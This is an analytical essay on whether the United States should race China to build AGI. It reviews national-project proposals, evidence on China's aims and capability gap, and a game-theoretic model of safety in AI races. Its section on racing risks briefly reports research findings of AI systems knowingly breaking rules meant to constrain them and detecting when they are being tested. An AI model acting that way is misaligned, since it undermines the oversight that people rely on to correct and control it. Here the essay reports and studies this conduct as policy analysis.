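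Their project would need a new data centre in a remote part of the country, using about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. They considered existing sites too easy to attack. Former special forces soldiers who toured one told them that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion facility for six months or more. Many data centre parts also came from China, and a single Taiwanese company made 70 per cent of the small chips that monitor servers, which a spy could use to break into the servers.

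Harris and Harris preferred to have the Department of Energy oversee the project, as it has experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets. Most specialists they consulted thought the government would be bad at running the project day to day, so the companies would do the technical work. Private investors would pay to make the AI more capable and share in profits from any model that was safe to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI, because investors had little reason to.

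Harris and Harris promised a "decisive – possibly permanent – advantage". They redacted much of their discussion of how the United States would use it, but the visible text refers to tools for delaying and disrupting rivals. China has a larger part in this plan than in Aschenbrenner's. Its three steps were, in order, to slow China's progress, secure American laboratories, and advance towards superintelligence.

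The order of those steps follows from their most original argument, that the United States had no real lead to protect because Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Until the laboratories were secure, they argued, faster American progress would help China at least as much as it helped the United States. Someone could therefore accept the competition premise and still conclude that the country should not speed up yet.

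Their public evidence for the spying is good, but it supports only part of their claim. A former Google engineer had stolen AI secrets for Chinese firms, hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into Microsoft's systems, and a Chinese group had tried to trick OpenAI's staff into revealing passwords. These cases show that Chinese spies were trying hard and sometimes succeeded. The claim about every laboratory relies on anonymous insiders and security professionals, whom readers cannot question.

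They also thought that a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI might be the first step in a national strategy for superintelligence. They valued it at $275 billion by adjusting for China's lower prices, but at the ordinary exchange rate it was about $137 billion. The money was a five-year financing programme from the Bank of China for companies throughout the AI industry, so it is evidence of an industrial policy more than of a superintelligence project.

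Harris and Harris were more open than the USCC about the risk of losing control of superintelligence. They warned that it might be impossible for anyone to control, and that leaders in a race would be tempted to explain away the warning signs. They wanted several leaders with different responsibilities to approve the riskiest training runs, and a senior official for AI control who reported to the head of the project. They also argued that better intelligence on China would give the United States the option of not building superintelligence at all.

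That choice makes it easier to see what their plan would look like without a race with China. The urgency and the case for offensive operations would mostly disappear. The case for securing laboratories and preventing one person from controlling a superintelligence would remain, since they applied it to private companies too. The remaining plan would be closer to regulation than to a Manhattan Project.

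### What these proposals took from the commission

Three kinds of evidence could connect these proposals to the commission or SCSP: a citation, a person who worked on both, and distinctive shared language.

| Proposal | Citations | People | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Neither body appears in his chapters on China and the project | He thanks AI researchers and safety funders, none of them former commissioners | "The United States must win" |
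| USCC | None in the recommendation | No member had sat on the commission | "Strategic competition", "first mover advantages" |
| Harris and Harris | They credit the USCC and Aschenbrenner with making the idea prominent | They consulted Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of Schmidt's | "Decisive strategic advantage" |

Shared language is the easiest evidence of the commission's influence to find, but it is also the least reliable. Schmidt and Work wrote in 2021 that "we must win", and Aschenbrenner used almost the same words, but so did many politicians who had read neither. "Strategic competition" was a standard phrase in Washington before the commission's first report. The USCC's remarks about first movers resemble the commission's, and its staff would certainly have known of the commission's work. It is reasonable to think that the commission helped make such phrases normal in official reports,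 though the texts cannot prove it.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes instead from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. The idea that such a lead could come from AI improving itself goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. In 2013 Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of several teams racing to build powerful AI, in which each team takes more risks the more it fears losing. The people Aschenbrenner thanks for formative discussions include Shulman; Holden Karnofsky, who led one of the largest funders of AI safety research; and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence.

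These writers mostly presented a race as a danger to avoid. Aschenbrenner agreed with them that the first superintelligence could be decisive, but he believed America must build it first. He explicitly broke with the "doomers", his name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He credited them with foresight but thought that their calls for a pause were unworkable and that they ignored the threat from authoritarian governments.

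The dates also suggest that the idea of a national project developed inside the AI industry. SCSP mentioned the Manhattan Project in connection with AGI in May 2024, a month before Aschenbrenner's essay, but he wrote that he had been discussing such a project with friends in San Francisco for the past year. Harris and Harris traced their interest to conversations with friends at OpenAI in 2020. While preparing their earlier report, they met a laboratory researcher who wanted them to recommend nationalising advanced AI. SCSP did not publish its plan for several Manhattan Projects until two months after the USCC's recommendation, so it may have followed the others on this point.

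The two groups had some ties. Jason Matheny, the commissioner who founded CSET, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Karnofsky's organisation was CSET's main early funder. The USCC drew on CSET's research in its chapter on AI. Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", the March 2025 paper that opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Either group could have picked up ideas from the other through these connections.

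The later argument combined the idea of a technology contest with China, which came from officials and the commission, with AI safety researchers' belief that the contest might have a single, permanent winner. The commission had set AGI aside, so a proposal to race for AGI could not have come from its reports alone.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

In 2019, the commission contrasted AI with the Manhattan Project because AI development was public and led by companies. Critics of the later proposals object on similar grounds.

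The clearest difference from the Manhattan Project is secrecy. Harris and Harris reported that everyone they asked, from intelligence officers to energy experts, agreed that the United States could not hide a superintelligence project, because it would use too much electricity. China would know about it from the start and could speed up its own work or try to sabotage the American effort. The United States kept the atomic bomb secret from Germany and Japan until using it, although Soviet spies had learned of it.

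The funding also differs from that of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $27 billion in today's terms. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, an amount equal to nearly a fifth of annual federal discretionary spending. No private investor was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1942, whereas a national AGI project would have to take over, or pay for, an industry already pursuing AGI with its own money.

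The Manhattan Project scientists also knew what they were making. They could calculate roughly how a bomb would work and test one in the desert, and a finished bomb did nothing until someone used it. AGI has no agreed definition or test, and its builders may not be able to predict or control what it does.

Kuiken replied that the Manhattan Project, like the Apollo programme, was a set of contracts with industry. He was right about the history. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built and ran the reactors that made plutonium. Aschenbrenner also expected a project that would rely on companies much more than the nuclear programme did. His wartime example was Boeing, which built the B-29 bomber for the military at a greater cost than the atomic bomb and later used what it had learned to make passenger jets.

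This reply defends the comparison by weakening it. If the Manhattan Project is only an example of a large and urgent public contract, the B-29 or the Covid-19 vaccine programme would do as well. Advocates chose the atomic bomb because it suggests that the first country to finish gains control over the rest, which neither of the other examples does.

Even the bomb gave the United States a monopoly for only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949 with help from stolen American designs. A lead in AGI might last longer if AI speeds up its own development, or less time if thieves can copy the software. The race with Germany is also a warning that a project can outlast the fear that started it. American and British scientists began their work because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that the German programme was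 far behind, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for that reason.

### What the government has done

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he compared "in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order also describes the United States as in a race for global technology dominance in AI, so it adopts both the competition premise and the Manhattan Project comparison favoured in the AGI proposals. But the mission has a different purpose, which is to speed up scientific research in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology, new materials and quantum computing.

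The Department of Energy, which Harris and Harris had suggested for a superintelligence project, runs the mission. It is combining the supercomputers of its national laboratories with decades of government research data, AI models trained for science, and laboratories where robots carry out experiments. The order gave the department 270 days to show the system working on at least one scientific problem. In December 2025, 24 organisations agreed to collaborate, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

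The Genesis order does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It leaves the AI companies independent and their most advanced work outside government control. It also sets no budget. In December 2025 the department announced a little over $320 million for the mission, about a thousandth of what Harris and Harris expected the cloud companies to spend on infrastructure that year. The department's stated goal was to double the productivity of American research within ten years, which would be valuable whether or not China was competing.

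In some ways the mission is closer to the commission's plan for shared research computing than to the later proposals, because the order allows for outside researchers to use the system, subject to security rules.

The Super Intelligence Force, which the government announced in October 2026, sounds more like what Aschenbrenner and Harris and Harris proposed, but its name alone does not make it a national AGI project. The proposals called for contracts with the leading laboratories, a secure computing cluster and a clear chain of command over the most capable systems. If the force only coordinates agencies or advises the president, it would be closer to the White House technology council that the commission asked for in 2020.

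## Is China running the race that the premise describes?

The proposals for a national AGI project assume that China is in the race too. That assumption combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- China aims to lead the world in AI.
- China aims to build AGI or superintelligence first.
- China's military would turn a lead in AI into dominance.
- China is close enough to overtake the United States.

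### The aim of leading in AI

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set a 2030 target for the core AI industry of 1 trillion yuan a year, or about $150 billion at the time. The commission was right to read this as a serious ambition to lead.

Later Chinese plans focus more on using AI than on leading in it. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" guidelines for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It set targets of more than 70 per cent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The guidelines also call for "a thriving open-source ecosystem", as Jin and colleagues note. China could meet all these targets while American companies kept the best models.

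The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 is more urgent. According to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026), it calls for Communist Party bodies to take "extraordinary measures" to make the country more self-reliant in technology. The main concern is chips. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a House committee, describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but its purpose is to build a semiconductor supply chain that foreigners cannot cut off. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks American export controls pushed this effort "into high gear", which would make China's closest equivalent to a wartime project partly a response to US policy.

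The central government does not fully control the country's AI industry. Lin argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has. China has about 5,100 AI companies, which poach each other's researchers and fight price wars. In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent, and its largest rivals followed within days. More than 30 provincial governments back their own favourites, and the province of Anhui said it was investing in AI to compete with other regions, not for national security. This fits poorly with the American picture of a single state-directed effort, but it does not cast doubt on Beijing's aim for China to lead in AI, which it has stated for nine years.

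### The aim of building AGI first

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the race to superintelligence a "dangerous fiction". He is referring specifically to the story that China is racing to build superintelligence and use it for lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

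Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the premise's account of what China is doing, but he accepts that superintelligence could bring such dominance. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he calls it plausible that AI will one day let the leading country hold its advantage indefinitely.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the evidence for his view in more detail. The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is a fuller statement of his case and not independent support for it. Its main points about China are:

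- The AI Plus guidelines do not mention AGI or superintelligence.
- The new five-year plan mentions general AI only cautiously, with a promise to "explore development paths" for it.
- The government has not brought the country's computing power together, which a state project to build AGI would need.
- China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, not to a decisive weapon.
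- The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean something much less dramatic than an American would.

The article also traces the story to Americans who benefited from it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

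Rendall and colleagues reach a similar but more careful conclusion, that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. The qualification matters because a government could leave its most important project out of its published plans. But such a project would need many advanced chips, which China is short of, and would be hard to hide. The White House has said that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is correct, Washington can trace at least some large training projects, even abroad.

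There is also evidence that China does want AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, told officials to attach importance to developing general AI. The state supports the two Beijing institutes that SCSP cited in its AGI memo. However, one of them, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, takes a different approach from the American laboratories. Its head, Zhu Songchun, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and believes that a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

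The statements of Chinese companies are harder to dismiss. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said AGI is the company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba beside Meta among the established companies trying to build superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI. These companies have far less money than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Chan.

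Some Chinese companies are therefore trying to build AGI, but there is no good public evidence that their government is organising a race to get there first. Ó hÉigeartaigh is largely right about the state, but he overstates his case if he means to include the companies. The distinction between state and companies could matter less in future, because American companies also began pursuing AGI without a government plan, and Chinese law would let Beijing take control of whatever a Chinese company built. But the USCC called for a national programme on the grounds that China was already racing, and the public record does not support that claim.

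### The races that Chinese companies are running

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers and companies care more about "several different AI races": making models efficient, getting people to use them, and putting AI into machines.

Chinese companies pursue efficiency partly out of necessity, because they have fewer and weaker chips. Many of their models activate only some of their parts for each piece of text, which saves computing power. Others store their numbers less precisely, which makes the model smaller but somewhat reduces its quality. American companies use the same methods but depend on them less.

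The resulting models are often cheap, though the best ones have lost some of their price advantage. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot's newest model cost half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

Many Chinese companies try to win users by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. American companies still earn much more from their models, because most of the best ones are available only to paying customers.

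American export controls may have encouraged this openness. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied language-model projects to work on them, before and after major US policy announcements. The increase was about twelve times as large for projects associated with China as for those associated with the United States. Both governments had supported open-source AI before the strictest controls, so the controls did not start the trend. But a company that fears losing access to foreign technology has good reason to prefer software it can run and change itself.

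China is strongest at putting AI into physical products. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robots use many of the same parts as electric cars and smartphones, which China already makes in huge numbers. The government has also made AI-controlled machines a priority for a new $138 billion investment fund. Even here, the United States is ahead in some areas. Chan writes that people in the industry widely regard Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving technology.

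These activities are still a form of competition with the United States. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a contest over AI that "will shape the global balance of power for decades". It argues that cheap open models help China put AI into its factories and robots, where its use produces real-world data. In that account, open models and manufacturing strengthen each other without AGI. Chan also treats the rivalry as real in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, writing of "a contest between nations over global power and influence".

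Some American officials have come to define victory in the same terms. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer. China is certainly competing in that race, which is more like the contest over platforms, standards and markets that the commission described in 2021 than the race to superintelligence in later proposals. A country can lose ground in such a contest and recover, so it gives much less reason for an emergency programme.

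### What China's military is doing with AI

The State Council's 2017 plan includes a section on military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology and companies serve military ends. It calls for AI to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment. The section supports the commission's fear that a civilian breakthrough in China would soon reach the armed forces.

Purchasing records show that the policy has had some effect. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's CSET examined nearly 350 AI contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. They estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, for uses such as analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, and guiding unmanned vehicles. A CSET study of contracts from 2023 and 2024 found that private companies and civilian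 universities were winning work alongside the traditional state-owned suppliers.

The 2021 estimate was close to what the Pentagon was then spending on AI research, about $1.5 billion. The two figures do not cover the same things, and both countries keep some military spending secret. Still, the two armed forces appear to have been buying AI on a similar scale.

Chinese officers face some of the problems that the commission found in the Pentagon. In 2024 CSET's Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI in war and found that defence experts worried about their own military's data, communications networks and testing. Authors who want larger budgets may exaggerate such problems, as their American counterparts do. But the articles are evidence against the idea that China's military can easily turn any advance in AI into better weapons.

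A military also does not need its own country to lead in AI, because it can use models developed elsewhere. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had built a military chatbot on an early version of Llama, an American open-weight model from Meta. The best American models have become much more capable since then, but most of them are closed.

None of this shows that a lead in AI would give China dominance. That idea depends on Aschenbrenner's argument about an intelligence explosion, which Amadori and colleagues also describe. The argument would apply equally to the United States, Britain or a private company, so evidence about China's intentions cannot settle whether it is correct.

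Experts disagree about whether such an advantage is possible and whether it would last. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. Some analysts share Aschenbrenner's view that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Nobody has built a system that could test these predictions.

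China's leaders have accepted at least one limit on military AI. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the commitment the commission had hoped for in 2021. The statement does not cover other weapons. China's military clearly wants AI and is buying it, but the claim that AI would give it dominance depends on an untested theory about superintelligence.

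### How far behind China's best models are

Most measures of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable way to compare China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But it could miss a strong closed Chinese model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measure, using an index that combines results from many tests. For each open-weight model, it identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

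A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese model appears, so the figure depends on when it is measured. It was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights, or about 52 days if the release is dated to 23 October, when customers could first use the model online. On release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95, so the best Chinese models seem to be arriving sooner after their American equivalents, although three models are weak evidence of a trend.

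Epoch AI (2026), a research group with its own index, found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was about three months, so by this measure China had not been catching up.

The gap is larger for cyber attack and defence. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged one of those models, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable" in cyber than the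 strongest closed American models.

Two foreign policy specialists have estimated how far China trails the United States in AI overall. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire put the gap at six to eight months. Jake Sullivan's estimate in October was about six months.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December | Overall test scores | About 3 months |
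| Epoch AI | January to May | Overall test scores, on average | 4 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | July | Cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Council on Foreign Relations | July | Expert judgement, overall | 6 to 8 months |
| The Harvard Crimson | October | Sullivan's judgement, overall | About 6 months |

The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how well it handles new work. Overall indexes that rely on public questions may make Chinese models look closer than they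 are.

Even the longest gap, however, is under a year. The commission's claim that China was a close competitor is much easier to defend in 2026 than it was in 2021.

### Unreleased models and scarce chips

Public scores leave out models that companies are still testing or keeping for themselves. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have a strong commercial reason to release quickly, because they compete for users by giving their models away. The real gap could therefore be some months larger than the public one. This matters most for the race to AGI, because if AI does begin to speed up AI research, it will do so first inside a company, with whatever model the company has, released or not.

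The American lead is larger when chips are taken into account. A benchmark compares one copy of each model, but a country's computing power determines how many copies it can run, how many experiments its researchers can try, and how large a model they can train next. The Harvard Crimson reported Sullivan's estimate that China makes only about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and the use of data centres abroad raise its effective share to nearly 40 per cent. If that is right, most of the computing power behind Chinese AI comes from foreign technology that the United States could try to cut off.

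China is trying to remove this weakness. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, Chan told Congress, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, but each is much less powerful than Nvidia's best. Export controls prevent Chinese factories from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so they use older ones, which waste more chips and make each chip more expensive. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced machine, but it is probably years from commercial use.

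Chinese companies also save effort by learning from American models. In a method called distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another model. American companies and the White House have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale without permission. McGuire sees further evidence in Kimi K3's tendency to identify itself as Anthropic's Claude. Distillation makes it cheaper to follow a leader but is much less useful for overtaking one, because the follower needs a better model to learn from. Chan adds that distillation cannot explain all of China's progress, because Chinese laboratories have published real advances of their own.

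McGuire, who thinks China is becoming more reliant on American technology, wants to cut it off from American computing power. Chan thinks the chip controls have slowed China for now but may speed up the development of its chip industry in the long run. Both could be right, because they are describing different periods. If China solves its chip problem, its electricity supply will be a large advantage. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American companies were struggling to find enough power for their data centres.

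### The 2021 forecast so far

The commission warned in March 2021 that China could surpass the United States in AI within ten years. More than half of that time has passed, and China has not done so overall. But the commissioners never said how they would measure this, and the comparison differs from one part of AI to another.

| Part of AI | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research papers | China publishes the most, and its citations have risen sharply relative to America's |
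| Open-weight models | China leads in quality and downloads |
| Humanoid robots | China leads in the capacity to make them, while American companies have some of the best software |
| Most capable models | The United States leads by months |
| Chips and computing power | The United States leads by a wide margin |

The commissioners' forecast has been most accurate about research papers, where their evidence was strongest. A lead in papers did not guarantee a lead in the most capable models, which turned out to depend heavily on chips and private investment. Jeffrey Ding's 2019 opinion that China was far behind in semiconductors still holds for the most advanced AI chips, even though Chinese models have improved enormously.

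China's best models could still overtake those of the United States by March 2031. The gap is only a few months, so one successful Chinese model or one failed American one could close it for a while. But a company that is always four months behind is only improving as fast as the leader. To get ahead, it would have to discover things before its rivals do, with fewer chips to test its ideas.

The commissioners also made their forecast conditional on current trends continuing, and those trends changed. The United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, and American companies began spending far more on AI after ChatGPT appeared. If China is still behind in 2031, supporters of the commission can say that its warning helped to prevent China from overtaking the United States, critics can say that it overstated the danger, and the result alone will not show who is right. Schmidt and Work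 also claimed in 2021 that China was already "an AI peer in many areas", which went beyond the evidence at the time but is a fair description of China in 2026.

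## Would acting on the premise make AI more dangerous?

China's government is not visibly racing to build superintelligence, but it might start if it became convinced that the United States was. Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), considered this kind of danger in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which looks at the risks of "the AI race narrative" as well as those of an actual race. They wrote the paper in November 2017, nine months before Congress created the commission.

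"An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks," a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that a race could tempt people to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. Talk of a race can do harm even when nobody is racing, because it makes slow and careful policy look like a way to lose. It can also start a race, since each government may take the other's talk as a plan. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, claimed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961 American intelligence agencies knew that the United States was ahead, but Kennedy's administration still ordered hundreds of new missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force over the following years.

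The commissioners could have heard this objection early. In April 2019, a month after they first met, *Killer Apps* described the arms race story as a mistaken view of AI's risks that "introduces significant new risks". The paper came from CNAS, where Work had been a senior fellow. A later collection of Cambridge essays also raised the fear that the race framing could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

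There is little evidence that this has happened with AI so far. The closest case is China's drive to make its own chips, which Chan thinks American export controls accelerated. But China was responding to a loss of supplies rather than to speeches about winning.

### How competition lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to show why rivals might take risks that none of them wants. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. The model has five quantities:

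- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* (the Greek letter mu) is the importance of skill. When it is high, a team gains little by cutting corners.
- *s* is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not mind who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

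Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. They suggested that teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions in response to the others.

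### A worked case with two teams

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader has a capability of 1.5 and the follower 1.1, so the gap is 0.4.

If enmity is 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success and will accept almost any risk to win. To be sure of staying ahead, the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.4, which gives it a score of 1.1. The follower could match that score only by taking no precautions, and its AI would then certainly cause a disaster. The leader therefore wins, but at a safety level of 0.4 its own AI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

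If enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.4, which would also give it an expected payoff of 0.4. The follower has no reason to try, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

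These results are for one particular pair of capabilities. When *µ* is 2, the formulas give the following average chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

More hostility therefore raises the risk, and so does more knowledge. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer precautions. For a team that knows nothing, taking fewer precautions brings a small gain in its chance of winning and a certain loss of safety. Here the loss is at least as large as the gain, so the team takes full precautions. But if *µ* is 1 and enmity is 1, two teams that know nothing still face a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

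Extra teams usually make disaster more likely. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* still at 2, the chance is 60 per cent if they know nothing and about 67 per cent otherwise. The model is useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or the importance of skill in real AI development.

### How well the model fits the United States and China

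The model fits the two countries in some important ways. A superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten both of them, whichever built it, and no higher authority can make them take precautions. Each also knows a good deal about the other's progress from test scores, published models and spying, so their situation is closest to the bottom row of the table.

The assumption that finishing first decides everything is more doubtful. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. That would be true if AI began to improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up, but it isn't true in 2026, when Chinese companies can be months behind and still win many users.

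The model also leaves out much of what governments can do, such as watching each other for years, changing course, making agreements or attacking a rival's project. Governments also disagree about the danger. In the model, every team knows exactly how much risk it takes on by neglecting safety, but an official who thinks superintelligence is harmless might neglect safety without any hostility to China.

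Finally, most of the racing is between companies. A leading American AI company's closest competitors are usually other American companies, which it dislikes much less than the US government dislikes the prospect of Chinese dominance. A national AGI project could merge these companies, and Armstrong and colleagues thought that mergers were the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But it could also turn a commercial rivalry into a military one. By their formulas, if teams know each other's capabilities, going from five teams with an enmity of 0.5 to two teams with an enmity of 1 would lower the chance of disaster only from 45 to 42 per cent.

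### Three risks of a race to superintelligence

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues argued that a race between the United States and China would expose both countries to three risks.

The first risk is that the United States might lose, since at most one country can win the race. If American policy provoked China into racing and China won, the United States would be worse off than if it had never started the race.

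The second is war. AI is harder to count or measure than missiles, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. A country that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues thought a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories would become more dangerous. They were less sure that either country would start a war just to stop the other's AI programme, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they noted that the United States had been willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

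The third is that people lose control of AI altogether. A race would leave less time, money and staff for safety research, and would encourage secrecy. Rendall and colleagues already saw warning signs, including AI systems that knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them and systems that could tell when they were being tested. They also cited a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey measures opinion, and AI has changed a lot since then. The observed behaviour is better evidence, but it shows only that current methods of control are unreliable, not that a superintelligence would escape.

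Rendall and colleagues concluded that both countries have "a vital interest in averting" such a race. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. They compared such sharing to the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons. They were more cautious about treaties, because countries might refuse the necessary inspections and because better algorithms might eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

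### Why a shared interest may not prevent a race

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. They rejected this case because they thought its supporters overestimated the rewards of winning and underestimated the risks. They later co-wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, so the two papers are not independent.

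Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had made a similar objection in *Time* in 2023. She argued that one side can get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but in AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she wrote that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

Armstrong and colleagues' way of valuing outcomes clarifies the disagreement. Suppose a country can either race and win, with a 60 per cent chance of success, or hold back and let a more careful rival win, with a 90 per cent chance of success.

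| Enmity | Value of racing | Value of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Race |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Race |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | Hold back |

Whether to race depends on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster that harms everyone. A country that thought the two equally bad would race even at a 99 per cent risk of disaster. People who agree completely about the technical dangers of AI can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad a Chinese victory would be.

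### Schmidt's case against a Manhattan Project

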